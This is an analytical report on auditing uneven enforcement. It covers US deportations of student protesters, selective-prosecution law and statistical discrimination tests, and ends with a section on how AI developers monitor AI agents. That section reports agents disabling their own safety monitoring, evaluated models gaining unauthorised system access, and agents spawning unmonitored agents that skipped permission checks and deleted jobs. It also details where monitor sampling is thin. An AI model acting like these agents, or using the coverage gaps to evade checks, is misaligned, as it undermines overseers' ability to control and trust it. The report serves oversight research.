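The 5,000 names led to only 100 to 200 reports. JTA's *Deportation filing confirms that Trump officials used Canary Mission list* (2025) says more than 75% of the referrals came from Canary Mission's list. Hatch called that list "the most inclusive" and said his office had also looked at names from Betar, another pro-Israel group. JTA dates the team to 2019, but the plaintiffs' lawyers say it was created in early 2025. JTA may have misread Hatch's remark, quoted by Good Morning America, that he had not seen this process used since 2019.

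The later steps did little to correct the one-sided list. Watson agreed that he had referred every case in which he received a report. Armstrong testified that calling for an arms embargo on Israel could be grounds for deportation. The memo on Rümeysa Öztürk, a student who had co-written an opinion article, recommended deporting her even though it acknowledged that the immigration agency had supplied no evidence that she had engaged in antisemitic activity or publicly supported terrorism.

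The number of reports Hatch reviewed also suggests unusual attention from senior leadership. His office produces 25,000 to 30,000 reports a year, and he reviews about 1,000, or roughly 4%. He reviewed at least half of the reports on student protests, about 100 in all.

Hatch maintained that the reports followed standard practice and contained only facts, according to The Harvard Crimson. Even if both claims are true, the selection could still be unfair. If analysts write accurate reports only about people on one side of an argument, everyone on the other side is exempt.

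### What the trial established about AI

Press reports and the lawsuit described a larger role for AI than officials did in their testimony. Axios reported in March 2025 that the State Department was starting "Catch and Revoke", a programme that would use AI to search student visa holders' social media accounts. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *AAUP v. Rubio* (2025) describes a similar allegation by the plaintiffs. But an allegation in a complaint is not a finding, and the officials described a slower method, in which human analysts worked through a list that a private website had compiled.

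AI could still have been used elsewhere. The State Department can revoke visas without a report from Hatch's office, and software could have searched for people whom his team never examined. It is well established that officials chose many of these names from Canary Mission, but no one has proved that an AI model chose any of them. How the names were chosen makes little difference to the people on the list. It matters more for the future, because 5,000 names overwhelmed an ordinary unit of analysts, whereas a language model could read the posts of every foreign student in the country.

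### The remedy and the appeal

On 22 January 2026 Young declared the policy unconstitutional and set it aside. He declined to issue the injunction the plaintiffs wanted, but created a quick way for the associations' members to challenge changes to their immigration status. The appeals court has suspended that protection.

Both sides have appealed. The plaintiffs' lawyers are asking for a permanent ban because, they say, the government denies that the policy exists but claims the right to keep using the same powers (Knight First Amendment Institute, *Knight Institute urges appeals court to uphold ruling invalidating Trump policy*). Rubio has defended the deportations under the foreign policy provision (Washington Examiner, *Judge finds Trump officials unlawfully targeted noncitizens for deportation over Gaza protests*). The government filed its latest brief on 29 October 2026, and at the end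 of November the case was awaiting a date for oral argument (Knight First Amendment Institute, *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio*). In August a second federal judge, Noël Wise in California, also ruled against deporting students for their speech (Associated Press, *Trump cannot deport students for criticizing Israel, judge rules*, 2026).

The lawsuit produced evidence that no statistical audit could have. The plaintiffs' lawyers first saw the reports during the trial, after Young ordered the government to hand them over. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Trial evidence reveals concerted effort to deport noncitizens for their political speech* recounts that the court published the reports on five students, along with referral letters, in January 2026. Officials also had to say under oath who had given them instructions. Such evidence is especially useful in American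 courts, where a disparity alone seldom proves a discriminatory purpose. But the published reports cover only a few prominent activists, so they cannot show how the government treated everyone else on the list.

### The security argument for secrecy

Governments have better reasons for secrecy at the border than in most benefit offices. Armstrong told the court, "If we get this stuff wrong, you get 9/11." Admitting a terrorist may cause irreversible harm, whereas wrongly approving a benefit costs the agency some money. The British tribunal also said that outsiders can combine small disclosures, each harmless, into a useful picture of how a system works. Organised gangs that arrange many sham marriages would have the motive and opportunity to do this.

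The argument for secrecy is strongest for watchlists, thresholds and anything an applicant can change or fake. Tomlinson pointed out that people cannot game a characteristic they cannot change, such as their nationality, and that gaming usually requires knowing how the factors combine as well as what they are. The Home Office had already disclosed the number of shared journeys as a factor, even though a couple could game it by booking more trips. This makes it harder to believe that all five remaining factors are too dangerous to name.

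Young acknowledged that security officials must often work in secret, but he made the government produce its reports, and the public saw redacted copies. The risk of missing an attacker is a good reason to hide how analysts search for attackers, but not to hide that they took names from a public website.

Judges can also examine secret material without publishing it. The British tribunal read all eight of the marriage model's criteria in private, but only to decide whether to release them. A court hearing a discrimination claim could read the same criteria and ask the Home Office to justify each one.

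## How the evidence was obtained and what the tests can prove

The lawyers who challenged the American deportations could ask a judge to order the government to hand over its reports, but outside auditors usually don't have that option. The table compares how the evidence was obtained in the six cases and which questions it left open.

| Case | Where the unevenness entered | How outsiders got the data | Test | What stayed unproved |
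|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive policing | Crime records, which reflect past patrols and who reports crime | Police records and a drug survey; forecasts in unprotected cloud storage | Forecasts compared with estimated drug use or with residents | How far the forecasts matched real differences in crime |
| Dutch student grants | The three-factor rule, then caseworkers' choice of whom to visit | A survey of lawyers; later, totals from the national statistics office | Selection rates by origin at each step | Whether inspectors' findings of abuse were right |
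| Amsterdam and Rotterdam | Past investigations used as training data | Records requests; a web file containing real records; tests run by city staff | Altered copies of records (Rotterdam); flag and error rates (Amsterdam) | Rotterdam's error rates; whether Amsterdam's reversed bias would have lasted |
| Universal Credit | The model's flags, possibly also staff decisions | State auditors, freedom of information requests, DWP's own reports | Ratios of flag rates and hit rates | Treatment by ethnicity; the number of honest people flagged |
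| US tax audits | The focus on overclaimed credits; missing records of fathers | A partnership between the Treasury and Stanford | Audit rates by estimated race; random audits | How the software weighs its inputs; whether reforms have worked |
| Visas and borders | Britain: a marriage model with mostly secret factors. US: a private website's list | Britain: freedom of information requests. US: court orders and testimony | Britain: red ratings by nationality. US: tracing how officials chose names | Britain: true rates of sham marriage. US: how officials treated the rest of the list |

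Outsiders got the PredPol and Rotterdam data partly by luck. The fullest figures on student grants, Smart Check and tax audits came from operators that cooperated, so an operator may have a long list of known faults partly because it was open.

The six cases are also a selected sample. Chien, Zink and Chen (2025), in *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*, studied 15 American lawsuits and regulatory actions over algorithms. They point out that people cannot challenge a system they do not know about. The worst cases may be among those no outsider has heard of.

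### The circular problem in United States v. Armstrong

An American court can order prosecutors to disclose how they chose a defendant, but the defendant must first produce some evidence of the discrimination that the records might reveal. This rule comes from a case that began in 1992, when federal prosecutors in Los Angeles charged Christopher Armstrong and four other Black men over sales of crack cocaine. The federal minimum sentence was ten years, while California law set three to five. The defendants argued that prosecutors would have left white sellers to the state courts. Their main evidence was a list showing that the defendant was Black in all 24 crack cases that the local federal public defender's office had closed in 1991.

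The trial judge ordered the government to list similar cases from the previous three years, give each defendant's race and explain how it decided whom to prosecute. The government refused, and the Supreme Court sided with it, eight to one. Rehnquist (1996) wrote for the majority in *United States v. Armstrong* that the defendants first had to produce some evidence that prosecutors had declined to charge people of other races in a similar position. He reasoned that disclosure takes up prosecutors' time and may reveal their strategy.

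McAdams (1998), in *Race and Selective Prosecution*, cites an earlier description of such rules as a Catch-22, because a defendant needs the government's records to make the showing required to obtain them. The government's lawyer, Drew Days, denied this. According to a transcript published by the U.S. Supreme Court, he told the justices that the government did not control the evidence and that the defendants could have searched their own files further. Rehnquist suggested looking in state court records for sellers of other races. McAdams accepts that this could in theory have worked for Armstrong. It would not help someone who claims that people of other races are never prosecuted, because no court has a record of them.

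Finding a few such people would also prove little by itself. Suppose the defendants had found ten white sellers whom federal prosecutors left to the state. If prosecutors charged 24 Black sellers and left 216 to the state, they charged one Black seller in ten. Even if they treated white sellers identically, there would be a 35% chance that they would charge none of the ten. But if they left only six Black sellers to the state, they charged 80% of the Black sellers, and chance could hardly explain why they charged none of the white ones. To tell these cases apart, the defendants would need to know how many Black sellers prosecutors had left to the state. McAdams would let a judge order disclosure when a link between race and prosecution is likely, given the available evidence and reasonable assumptions about the missing numbers.

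Rehnquist cited *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886) as an example of a successful claim. San Francisco had refused permits for laundries in wooden buildings to 200 Chinese applicants and granted them to 80 non-Chinese applicants. Because the city had decided on each application, there was a record of both approvals and refusals, whereas prosecutors seldom have a comparable list of people they never charged.

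The U.S. Supreme Court later applied the same rule in *United States v. Bass* (2002), reversing a disclosure order in a death-penalty case. Three federal appeals courts have set a lower standard for claims against police than for claims against prosecutors.

A defendant can still meet the standard with evidence from outside the government. Kseniia Petrova, a Russian researcher at Harvard, did not declare the frog embryos she brought through Boston's airport in February 2025. Customs officers cancelled her visa, and after she challenged her detention, prosecutors charged her with smuggling. A former customs lawyer testified that he had never seen such a prosecution in 35 years. In *Memorandum of Decision and Order on Defendant's Motion to Compel Discovery*, Dein (2026) found this and other evidence sufficient and ordered the government to disclose records.

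A second judge agreed in October. On 3 November prosecutors dropped the case, according to The Straits Times' *US moves to drop smuggling charges against Harvard scientist* (2026). They called Petrova's claims "meritless" but said continuing would take time from more important work. Schumer (2026), in *The Justice Department's Abandoned Frog Embryo Smuggling Case*, counts her among at least four defendants in President Trump's second term who have produced enough evidence of vindictive prosecution to meet the initial standard. Dropping the case let the government avoid disclosing the records, much as the Home Office avoided a hearing by suspending its visa tool.

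Sometimes a court relies on the operator's own statement. In Chicago, four people charged over a protest at an immigration facility asked for records that might show pressure from Washington. The judge narrowed the request, citing the prosecutors' statement that no relevant communications with the White House existed (Bloomberg Law, *Selective Prosecution Claim in Chicago ICE Protest Case Set Back*, 2026).

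### Choosing a benchmark

Auditors without internal records often start with a benchmark test, which compares each group's share of flags with its share of a wider population. The choice of population can decide the result, as it did in *Armstrong*. Rehnquist cited figures showing that more than 90% of the people sentenced for crack trafficking in 1994 were Black. If 90% of potential defendants were Black, 24 defendants chosen at random would all be Black about 8% of the time. Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, pointed out that 65% of people who had used crack were white. If at most 35% of potential defendants were Black, the probability that all 24 would be Black is less than one in 80 billion.

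Neither benchmark fits the question. Rehnquist's figure counted people sentenced in federal court, whom federal prosecutors had already chosen, so it could contain the bias the defendants alleged. Stevens's figure counted users, who may differ from sellers. Nobody had counted the right comparison group, which was people who had sold enough crack to face a federal charge.

Researchers who study traffic stops have looked for populations that the police did not select. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* describes several attempts. One team used the drivers who were not at fault in two-car crashes to estimate who was on the road. Others used stops prompted by radar or aerial patrols. Researchers also examine stops made after dark, when officers find it harder to see a driver's race. A police force can also compare each officer with colleagues who patrol the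 same area at the same time, but this would miss a bias they all share.

An auditor can also adjust the comparison for legitimate differences between people. In 2021 New York's financial regulator used this method to investigate whether the Apple Card discriminated against women, and found no unlawful discrimination. According to Chien and colleagues, the bank could explain each decision people had complained about by factors such as income, debts or credit score. An auditor who omits a relevant factor can find a false disparity, but one who adjusts for a factor that carries earlier discrimination can hide a real disparity. Tenants who sued SafeRent, a screening company, raised the problem of earlier discrimination in objecting to its use of credit scores.

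### When hit rates mislead

The economist Gary Becker proposed the outcome test to avoid the benchmark problem. The argument is that if officers require the same evidence before searching anyone, their searches should succeed equally often in every group. A lower hit rate for one group would mean that officers search its members on less evidence.

The argument fails when risk is spread differently within the groups. Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each, and officers search everyone with at least a 10% chance of carrying contraband.

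| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk people | 720 at 2% | 900 at 2% |
| High-risk people | 280 at 12% | 100 at 30% |
| Expected number carrying contraband | 48 | 48 |
| People searched | 280 | 100 |
| Hit rate | 12% | 30% |

Officers apply the same threshold to everyone, and contraband is equally common in both groups, but officers find it harder to tell who is carrying it in Group A. This could happen if innocent people in that group expect suspicion and therefore look nervous. Because of this difference, the hit rates wrongly suggest a double standard against Group A, and the search rates appear to confirm it.

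A single threshold can still burden the groups unequally. In this example, officers search 26% of the honest people in Group A and 7% of those in Group B. The outcome test checks only for a double standard, but European law on indirect discrimination could require the police to justify the difference.

The outcome test can also miss a real double standard. Suppose officers search people in Group C when the risk is at least 10%, but people in Group D only when it is at least 20%. Half of those they search in Group C have a risk of 12% and half have a risk of 40%, so the hit rate is 26%. Everyone they search in Group D has a risk of 26%, which gives the same hit rate. An auditor using this test would see no bias, even though officers would not have searched half of those people in Group C if they had been in Group D. If officers then applied the 20% threshold to both groups, Group C's hit rate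 would rise to 40%, and the test would wrongly suggest bias against Group D.

The two tests are more reliable together. Gaebler and Goel's *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) proved that, under one assumption, if officers search one group more often and find contraband in a smaller share of those searches, they must be using a lower threshold for searching that group. A higher rate of offending could explain the extra searches, but it would normally raise the hit rate as well.

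The assumption is that as risk increases, one group's share of the people at that level of risk must either keep rising or keep falling. Groups A and B break it, because group A accounts for 44% of the people at 2% risk, all of those at 12% and none at 30%. Gaebler and Goel found that the assumption approximately held in data on loans, bar exams, reoffending and police stops, and that moderate departures from it rarely led to a wrong answer. But they had to estimate people's risks from incomplete records. Their loan data, for example, included repayment only for people who had received a loan.

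The combined test, applied to 2.8 million stops by 56 Californian police agencies in 2022, indicated discrimination in searches of Black people by 33 agencies and of Hispanic people by 32. It was inconclusive for nearly all the others. The outcome test alone would have suggested that about a third of the agencies searched white people on less evidence than Black people, which conflicts with most other research.

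DWP applies a similar standard to its Universal Credit model, but counts inconclusive results as passes. In those cases, Gaebler and Goel would say only that the test found no proof of discrimination, which may still exist.

### Estimating the threshold itself

Search rates and hit rates cannot always show which group faces the lower search threshold. In one example from *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, officers search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, with hit rates of 39% and 44%. These figures fit thresholds of 30% for red drivers and 35% for blue drivers. If risk is spread differently among blue drivers, the figures fit a blue threshold of 25% equally well, which would mean that blue drivers, rather than red drivers, face discrimination.

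The threshold test tries to solve this by estimating each group's threshold and spread of risk together. *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* describes it as a hybrid of benchmark and outcome analysis. For each racial group in each police department, the auditor knows the search rate and the hit rate, and wants to estimate the average risk, how widely risks vary, and the threshold. With 100 departments and four groups, there are 800 known numbers and 1,200 unknown ones.

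The test therefore assumes that risk depends on one effect for the driver's group and another for the department:

average risk = logit⁻¹(group effect + department effect)

The function logit⁻¹ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A similar formula describes how widely risks vary. These two assumptions reduce the unknowns to 606, and the model then estimates thresholds that fit the results from all departments at once.

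Applied to 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina, the test gave these results:

| Drivers | Search rate | Hit rate | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

Officers searched Asian drivers less often than white drivers, and the estimated search thresholds for the two groups were close. The outcome test alone would suggest discrimination against Asian drivers, because searches of them had a lower hit rate. In Raleigh, the threshold test estimated that officers searched Black drivers when the chance of success reached 6% and white drivers when it reached 9%, which suggests bias against Black drivers. The outcome test would suggest bias against white drivers, because searches of Black drivers succeeded more often (16% against 13%).

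These thresholds depend on an assumed formula in which the difference in average risk between two groups, measured on the logit scale, is the same in every department. If that is wrong, the thresholds may be wrong too. Gaebler and Goel also object that the test is sensitive to the exact form of the model and that the data alone cannot determine the answer. A version introduced in *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (2017) runs more than 100 times faster, but this does not make the assumption more likely to hold. The test also needs figures from several offices, so it could not have worked on a single central system such as Smart Check.

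### Paired tests

In a paired test, the auditor submits two cases that are identical except for one characteristic and compares the results. This requires neither a benchmark nor hit rates. Lighthouse Reports did this in Rotterdam by changing the gender in every record and nothing else. A fixed model always gives the same score to the same record, so any difference must come from the change.

Human reviewers are less consistent, so the auditor needs enough pairs to rule out chance. Suppose officials decide 200 pairs of visa files, and the two files in each pair differ only in their colour rating. In 180 pairs, both files get the same decision. In the other 20, officials refuse only the red file in 16 pairs and only the green file in 4. If colour made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 85 such tests.

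A paired test measures the effect of the characteristic that the auditor changes, which may account for only a small part of the disparity. Parents in Rotterdam were heavily over-represented among people rated high risk, but changing parenthood alone made little difference to the rating. A paired test of DUO's rule that changed only a student's origin would have found no effect, because the rule did not use origin itself but factors correlated with it.

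The auditor must also decide how similar the two cases have to be. In Petrova's case, the government wanted to compare her only with people who had texted colleagues in advance, hidden frog embryos in two different bags and at first denied carrying biological material. Hardly anyone else would fit that description, and Dein considered the comparison too narrow. The cases should match in the respects relevant to the rule, but an operator allowed to choose them can make almost any case unique.

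### What unchecked people did

Auditors can count the people a system flagged and see what the checks found, but nobody knows what unchecked people did. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. It prevents auditors from calculating a base rate or a false positive rate without further assumptions. It does not affect comparisons of flag rates, as *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes, because these do not depend on who broke the rules.

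Suppose an agency checks 280 of 10,000 claimants and finds 44 violations. The base rate could be anywhere from 0.4%, if nobody else broke the rules, to 98%, if everybody else did.

An auditor can narrow this range if the records show why the agency checked some files and not others. Say 2,000 of the files lacked a document. The agency checked 200 of these and found 40 violations. It also checked 80 of the 8,000 complete files and found 4. Each checked file represents 10 files in the incomplete group and 100 in the complete group, so the estimated total is 40 × 10 + 4 × 100 = 800 violations, or 8% of all files. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) combines this kind of weighting with a model that predicts the missing outcomes. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) uses weighting to test whether another algorithm could be fairer or more accurate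 than the one in use.

Weighting fails if staff chose files based on something they did not record. For example, they may have picked the 80 complete files because something looked odd, while only 2% of the other 7,920 contain a violation. The true total would then be about 560, or 5.6%. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) examined this problem using house prices, making expensive homes up to ten times as likely to enter the sample of known prices. None of the methods it compared gave valid estimates, and stronger selection generally made the errors larger. DUO's caseworkers left no reproducible account of their choices, so weighting could not reliably have shown how common grant abuse was.

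Random checks avoid the problem because the agency knows everyone's chance of selection. However, auditors need large samples when violations are rare. An auditor would need about 1,900 checks in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a violation rate of 4% from one of 6%. Even with random selection, the results will still reflect any bias in how inspectors judge the evidence.

### Which tests need the operator's help

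| Test | What the auditor needs | Possible without the operator's cooperation? |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Flags by group and a suitable comparison population | Sometimes, with leaks, surveys or court files |
| Outcome | The results of checks by group | Rarely, unless the law requires disclosure |
| Threshold | Search and hit rates from several offices | Rarely, unless the law requires disclosure |
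| Paired | A copy of the model or a way to submit test cases | Only if the model leaks or the public can safely submit test cases |
| Random checks | The power to investigate people chosen by lot | No |

Outsiders can get evidence without a company's cooperation if the law requires the company to publish data. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires American mortgage lenders to report data on their lending, so applicants who sued Navy Federal Credit Union for racial discrimination in 2023 could cite research based on public data. But a company may not have collected the data that outsiders need. Allstate, an insurer accused of charging minorities unfairly high premiums, did not record its customers' race, so when it settled the case in 2007, it could not notify the people the settlement was meant to help.

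According to Chien and colleagues, operators under investigation often supply incomplete or inconsistent data, either because they keep poor records or because they deliberately withhold information. An audit's findings can depend on which records it uses, so an operator that chooses the records may influence the result without falsifying anything.

An operator could also invite auditors to examine only the fairest part of its system. Suppose a model flags 5% of the records it receives from each of two groups and is equally accurate for both. The model would pass any test that starts from those records. But if the operator records 90% of one group's activity and 30% of the other's, the system flags 4.5% of all activity in the first group and 1.5% in the second. An audit limited to DUO's risk score would similarly have missed the much larger disparity in home visits.

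Ignoring information can hide a double standard too. Gaebler and Goel mention American lenders who disregarded evidence of individual creditworthiness to justify refusing loans to racial minorities. Suppose half the applicants in a neighbourhood have a 95% chance of repaying and half have a 65% chance. A lender that looks only at the neighbourhood will estimate 80% for everyone. If it requires at least 85% from every applicant, it will refuse the whole neighbourhood, including people it would have accepted elsewhere. An auditor who sees only the lender's own estimates will find that it held everyone to the same threshold.

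Auditors can make selective enforcement harder to hide by choosing the records and dates themselves and following cases from data collection to penalty. They can also compare the operator's totals with independent sources, such as court files. An operator can still change the system's threshold after the audit, so a pass applies only to the version and period audited.

### Deliberate and accidental cases

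None of these tests can establish a motive. American courts ask whether the government acted "because of, not merely in spite of" a protected characteristic, a standard that Dein quotes from earlier rulings.

In the deportation case, evidence of purpose came from internal documents and sworn testimony, while Petrova's evidence was circumstantial. The investigation began at national headquarters, not with the customs officers who had stopped her, and only after another court had scheduled a hearing on her detention. Prosecutors also offered to resolve the criminal case if she left the country. But no court made a final ruling on her claim, so discriminatory purpose remains unproved.

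A direct admission might remove the need for statistics. In *Armstrong*, the Supreme Court left open whether defendants would still have to find comparable people of another race if prosecutors admitted to a discriminatory purpose.

The disparities in Dutch student grants, Universal Credit and American tax audits look accidental by this standard. Nobody has produced an instruction to target a protected group, and rules, data or priorities can explain at least part of each disparity. The British visa tool is harder to classify, because the Home Office might have defended the alleged use of nationality as a lawful way to set priorities.

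Once an operator knows about a disparity, even an accidental one, it can no longer claim to be unaware of it. DUO's officials knew before the system started that its selection was skewed, and DUO used it for more than a decade. An American court might still find that they acted in spite of the disparity rather than because of it. Auditors can create a similar record of what an operator knew by sending it their findings, noting the date and repeating the test later.

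## Where the monitoring of AI agents is uneven today

AI developers now monitor AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision. In doing so, they also monitor the employees and customers who set those tasks. If the monitoring is uneven, developers miss some harmful actions and scrutinize some users but not others who do the same work. Most of the known gaps come from deployment choices, such as which traffic to read, rather than from the monitor's design.

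### How one model monitors another

An agent leaves a record that typically includes its instructions, its written reasoning, the commands it ran and the results. People cannot read every record, since 30 million of them at ten minutes each would take 5 million hours. The developer gives them to another model with a list of things to look for, such as deceiving the user or sabotaging the task. This monitor scores each record, and a person decides whether to investigate the most worrying ones. Some developers also use faster checks that can block an action before it happens.

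OpenAI monitors the coding agents its staff use, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). These agents are sensitive because they can reach some company systems, including the code behind OpenAI's safeguards. The monitor is built on GPT-5.4 Thinking and has access to the whole conversation and the agent's reasoning. It assigns a category and severity level within 30 minutes of the end of a session.

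In five months the monitor reviewed tens of millions of runs. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for dangers such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them because staff were testing the system. OpenAI found that agents were sometimes too eager to get past restrictions when pursuing a user's goal, but saw no sign of motives beyond the task. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that agents had weakened its safety monitoring in two cases, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*.

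A thousand alerts in five months is about 45 a week. If there were 30 million runs, only one in 30,000 produced such an alert. The model therefore makes almost all the decisions about which runs deserve attention, and any unevenness in its judgement affects nearly everything people see.

### What 99.9% coverage leaves open

The monitor covered more than 99.9% of OpenAI's internal coding traffic, and most of the rest was in custom or local setups. That is far better coverage than most of the public bodies described earlier could claim for their checks, but it does not set an upper limit on how many incidents OpenAI may be missing.

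Suppose 30,000 of 30 million runs were unwatched and each of the 1,000 alerts was an incident. The number of incidents missed depends on how often the unwatched runs go wrong.

| Share of unwatched runs that go wrong | Unseen incidents | Unseen incidents as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0033% (as in watched runs) | 1 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 30 | 2.9% |
| 1% | 300 | 23% |
| 10% | 3,000 | 75% |

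If the incident rate in unwatched runs were 1%, those runs would account for almost a quarter of all incidents, despite being only a tenth of a percent of the traffic. That rate is 300 times the rate in watched runs, so it may well be too high. But the unwatched runs are not a random sample. Someone who builds a custom setup may be doing unusual work, and the setup may lack the permissions and instructions that restrict agents elsewhere. How much difference this makes cannot be estimated from the watched runs, but OpenAI could examine some unwatched ones. If it drew 300 of them at random and found no incidents, it could be fairly confident that the rate was below 1%.

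The monitor can also miss incidents in the traffic it covers. If it catches four out of five, it would have missed another 250 besides the 1,000 it found, nearly as many as in the 1% example. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot yet measure the monitor's catch rate confidently on real traffic. It reports that the monitor flagged every case that employees had raised separately. This is reassuring, but employees mostly report what they notice, and a small number of reports would prove little. If they had raised 20 cases, a monitor that caught all 20 could still be missing up to about 14% of similar ones.

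### Sampling rates at Anthropic

Anthropic publishes more detail about how its coverage varies. Its main system has two monitors that read internal traffic after the event. How much they read depends on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. In an April 2026 alignment risk update, Anthropic gave the following rates for "most internal users".

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share read |
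|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning, from the most common agent scaffolds | The output | 100% |
| Other output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | The output | 5% |
| Actions by agents in the most common scaffolds | The prompt and the output | 25% |
| Other requests with signs of tool use | The prompt and the output | 0.2% |
| All traffic | The prompt and the output | 0.02% |

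The fuller monitor also reads anything the output-only monitor flags. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic had moved the fuller monitor to a newer model by August, but the rates were the same.

The fuller monitor samples 25% of actions in common scaffolds and 0.2% of similar actions elsewhere, a 125-fold difference. The gap is smaller for whole runs, because a run usually contains many actions. If actions are sampled independently, the monitor has a 94% chance of reviewing at least one action in a ten-action run in a common scaffold. Elsewhere, the chance is 2% for ten actions and 18% for a hundred.

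Monitoring agents in common scaffolds more closely may be a sensible use of a limited budget if those agents do most of the risky work. Reading less elsewhere saves computing power, and Anthropic can still claim to cover most of its agent use. But the reasoning resembles that of a police force that patrols where it has found crime before. Anthropic needs evidence from the thinly covered traffic to show that this traffic deserves less attention.

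The 0.02% sample of all traffic could provide some of that evidence, because it works like random checks. Out of ten million exchanges, it would pick 2,000. That is enough to measure a problem that affects 1% of exchanges, but the sample would probably contain no example of a problem that affects one in 100,000. Anthropic also acknowledged in August that this part of the coverage was inconsistent. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a detailed commentary, argues that every output should have some random chance of being checked, however harmless it seems. This is sound advice and would cost little at a low sampling rate.

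More selection happens after the first flag. In April the fuller monitor flagged about 1% of the traffic it read, and a second stage discarded 95% of those flags, leaving about five per 10,000 exchanges. Software then summarised the most concerning cases, and researchers read about 50 runs a week from the two monitors combined.

The second stage prioritizes actions that could contribute to a catastrophe. In two incidents, an agent mistakenly deleted large numbers of jobs from a computing cluster. The monitor flagged the exchanges, but the later steps did not bring them to a researcher's attention, probably because of this emphasis, though Anthropic would have liked to see them. An auditor who looked only at the monitor's first flags would count both incidents as monitoring successes.

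Testing and training had separate arrangements, and the April system did not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, or most evaluations. In July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which models under evaluation had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models ran without cyber safeguards in an outside company's test environment, which had internet access by mistake. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its earlier work on monitoring had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It had watched some high-risk evaluations live but generally reviewed only a sample of records afterwards. By the end of August it had extended its internal monitoring to most other uses of agents built on its frontier models.

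OpenAI's 99.9% figure concerns coding agents, whereas Anthropic's lowest sampling rates apply to a much broader range of traffic, so comparing them does not show which company watches its agents better. Anthropic has also been more open about its failures, so more of them are known.

### Employees and contractors outside the system

Insiders can have more access than any customer and less supervision. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored had given an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other unmonitored agents that skipped the usual permission checks. Anthropic noticed when one of them deleted a large number of jobs. ai.rud.is recounts that Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no record to confirm this. New controls would very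 likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks, but when Anthropic published its account, its monitoring still did not cover every employee or all use of such clusters.

From May 2025 to April 2026, a mistake gave a larger group, about 50,000 contractors who rated Anthropic's models, access without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant only for internal use had switched the filters off. The same setting stopped the company from recording what the filters would have caught, so nobody received a warning during those eleven months.

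However, Anthropic still had the raw transcripts of the 133 million conversations and later used a model to check them. The model marked 1,197 as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from contractors hired to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic could investigate these conversations because it had kept them, but it could not establish what one agent had intended on the company's own cluster. Storing records can therefore limit the damage from a gap in monitoring, even if nobody reads them at the time.

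Both of these gaps look accidental. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) is about insiders who might exploit such gaps deliberately. It argues that people who seize power have always needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. Sufficiently capable AI could do much of these people's work instead. A company executive or head of government with exclusive access to the best systems, and no effective oversight of how they use them, would then need few human accomplices. The paper recommends that rules against such misuse bind leaders as well as ordinary users, and that more than one group have access to the most powerful capabilities.

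The argument concerns AI more capable than the coding agents in these incidents, and neither incident involved an attempt to gain power. But it shows why the share of employees or traffic monitored is a weak measure of coverage. Covering the few people who control a company's models, its computing clusters and the monitor itself matters much more than average coverage, and a company that monitors 99% of its staff may still exempt them.

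Companies can have legitimate reasons for some exemptions. Lawyers and personnel managers handle confidential material, and researchers who test monitors have to make agents misbehave on purpose. OpenAI addresses the privacy problem by having software read everything and showing people only the interactions that look problematic. Anthropic excludes some uses other than coding from its monitoring but logs most of them, so it can at least investigate those later. Under its safety policy, Anthropic also aims to keep logs of all critical AI development and search them for concerning behaviour by employees as well as by models. Meeting that goal would remove the kind of exemption involved in the cluster incident.

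### Customers whose data the developer does not keep

Monitoring differs between customers mainly in whether the developer keeps their prompts and the model's answers. A filter can check each request as it arrives, but some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. For example, a company's account that normally handles customer service during office hours might send thousands of requests about computer code one night. Each request may look ordinary, but together they suggest that someone has stolen the company's credentials. A developer that deletes each request immediately cannot see this pattern.

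By default, OpenAI keeps logs of business customers' requests for up to 30 days to detect abuse, or longer if the law or a risk of harm requires it. Customers can apply for zero data retention, which keeps their content out of these logs and makes them responsible for making sure their users follow the rules. Automated checks still run, but OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that these checks have evaluated each interaction individually.

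On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention for its most capable models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, even for organisations that had zero retention on older models. Nothing changed for individual consumers, because Anthropic already kept their conversations for safety purposes, according to its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains why many business customers objected. Some hold legal documents, unpublished financial information or drug safety reports, and strict rules govern who may see these. If another company stores such data, they may also have to notify every client and change contracts.

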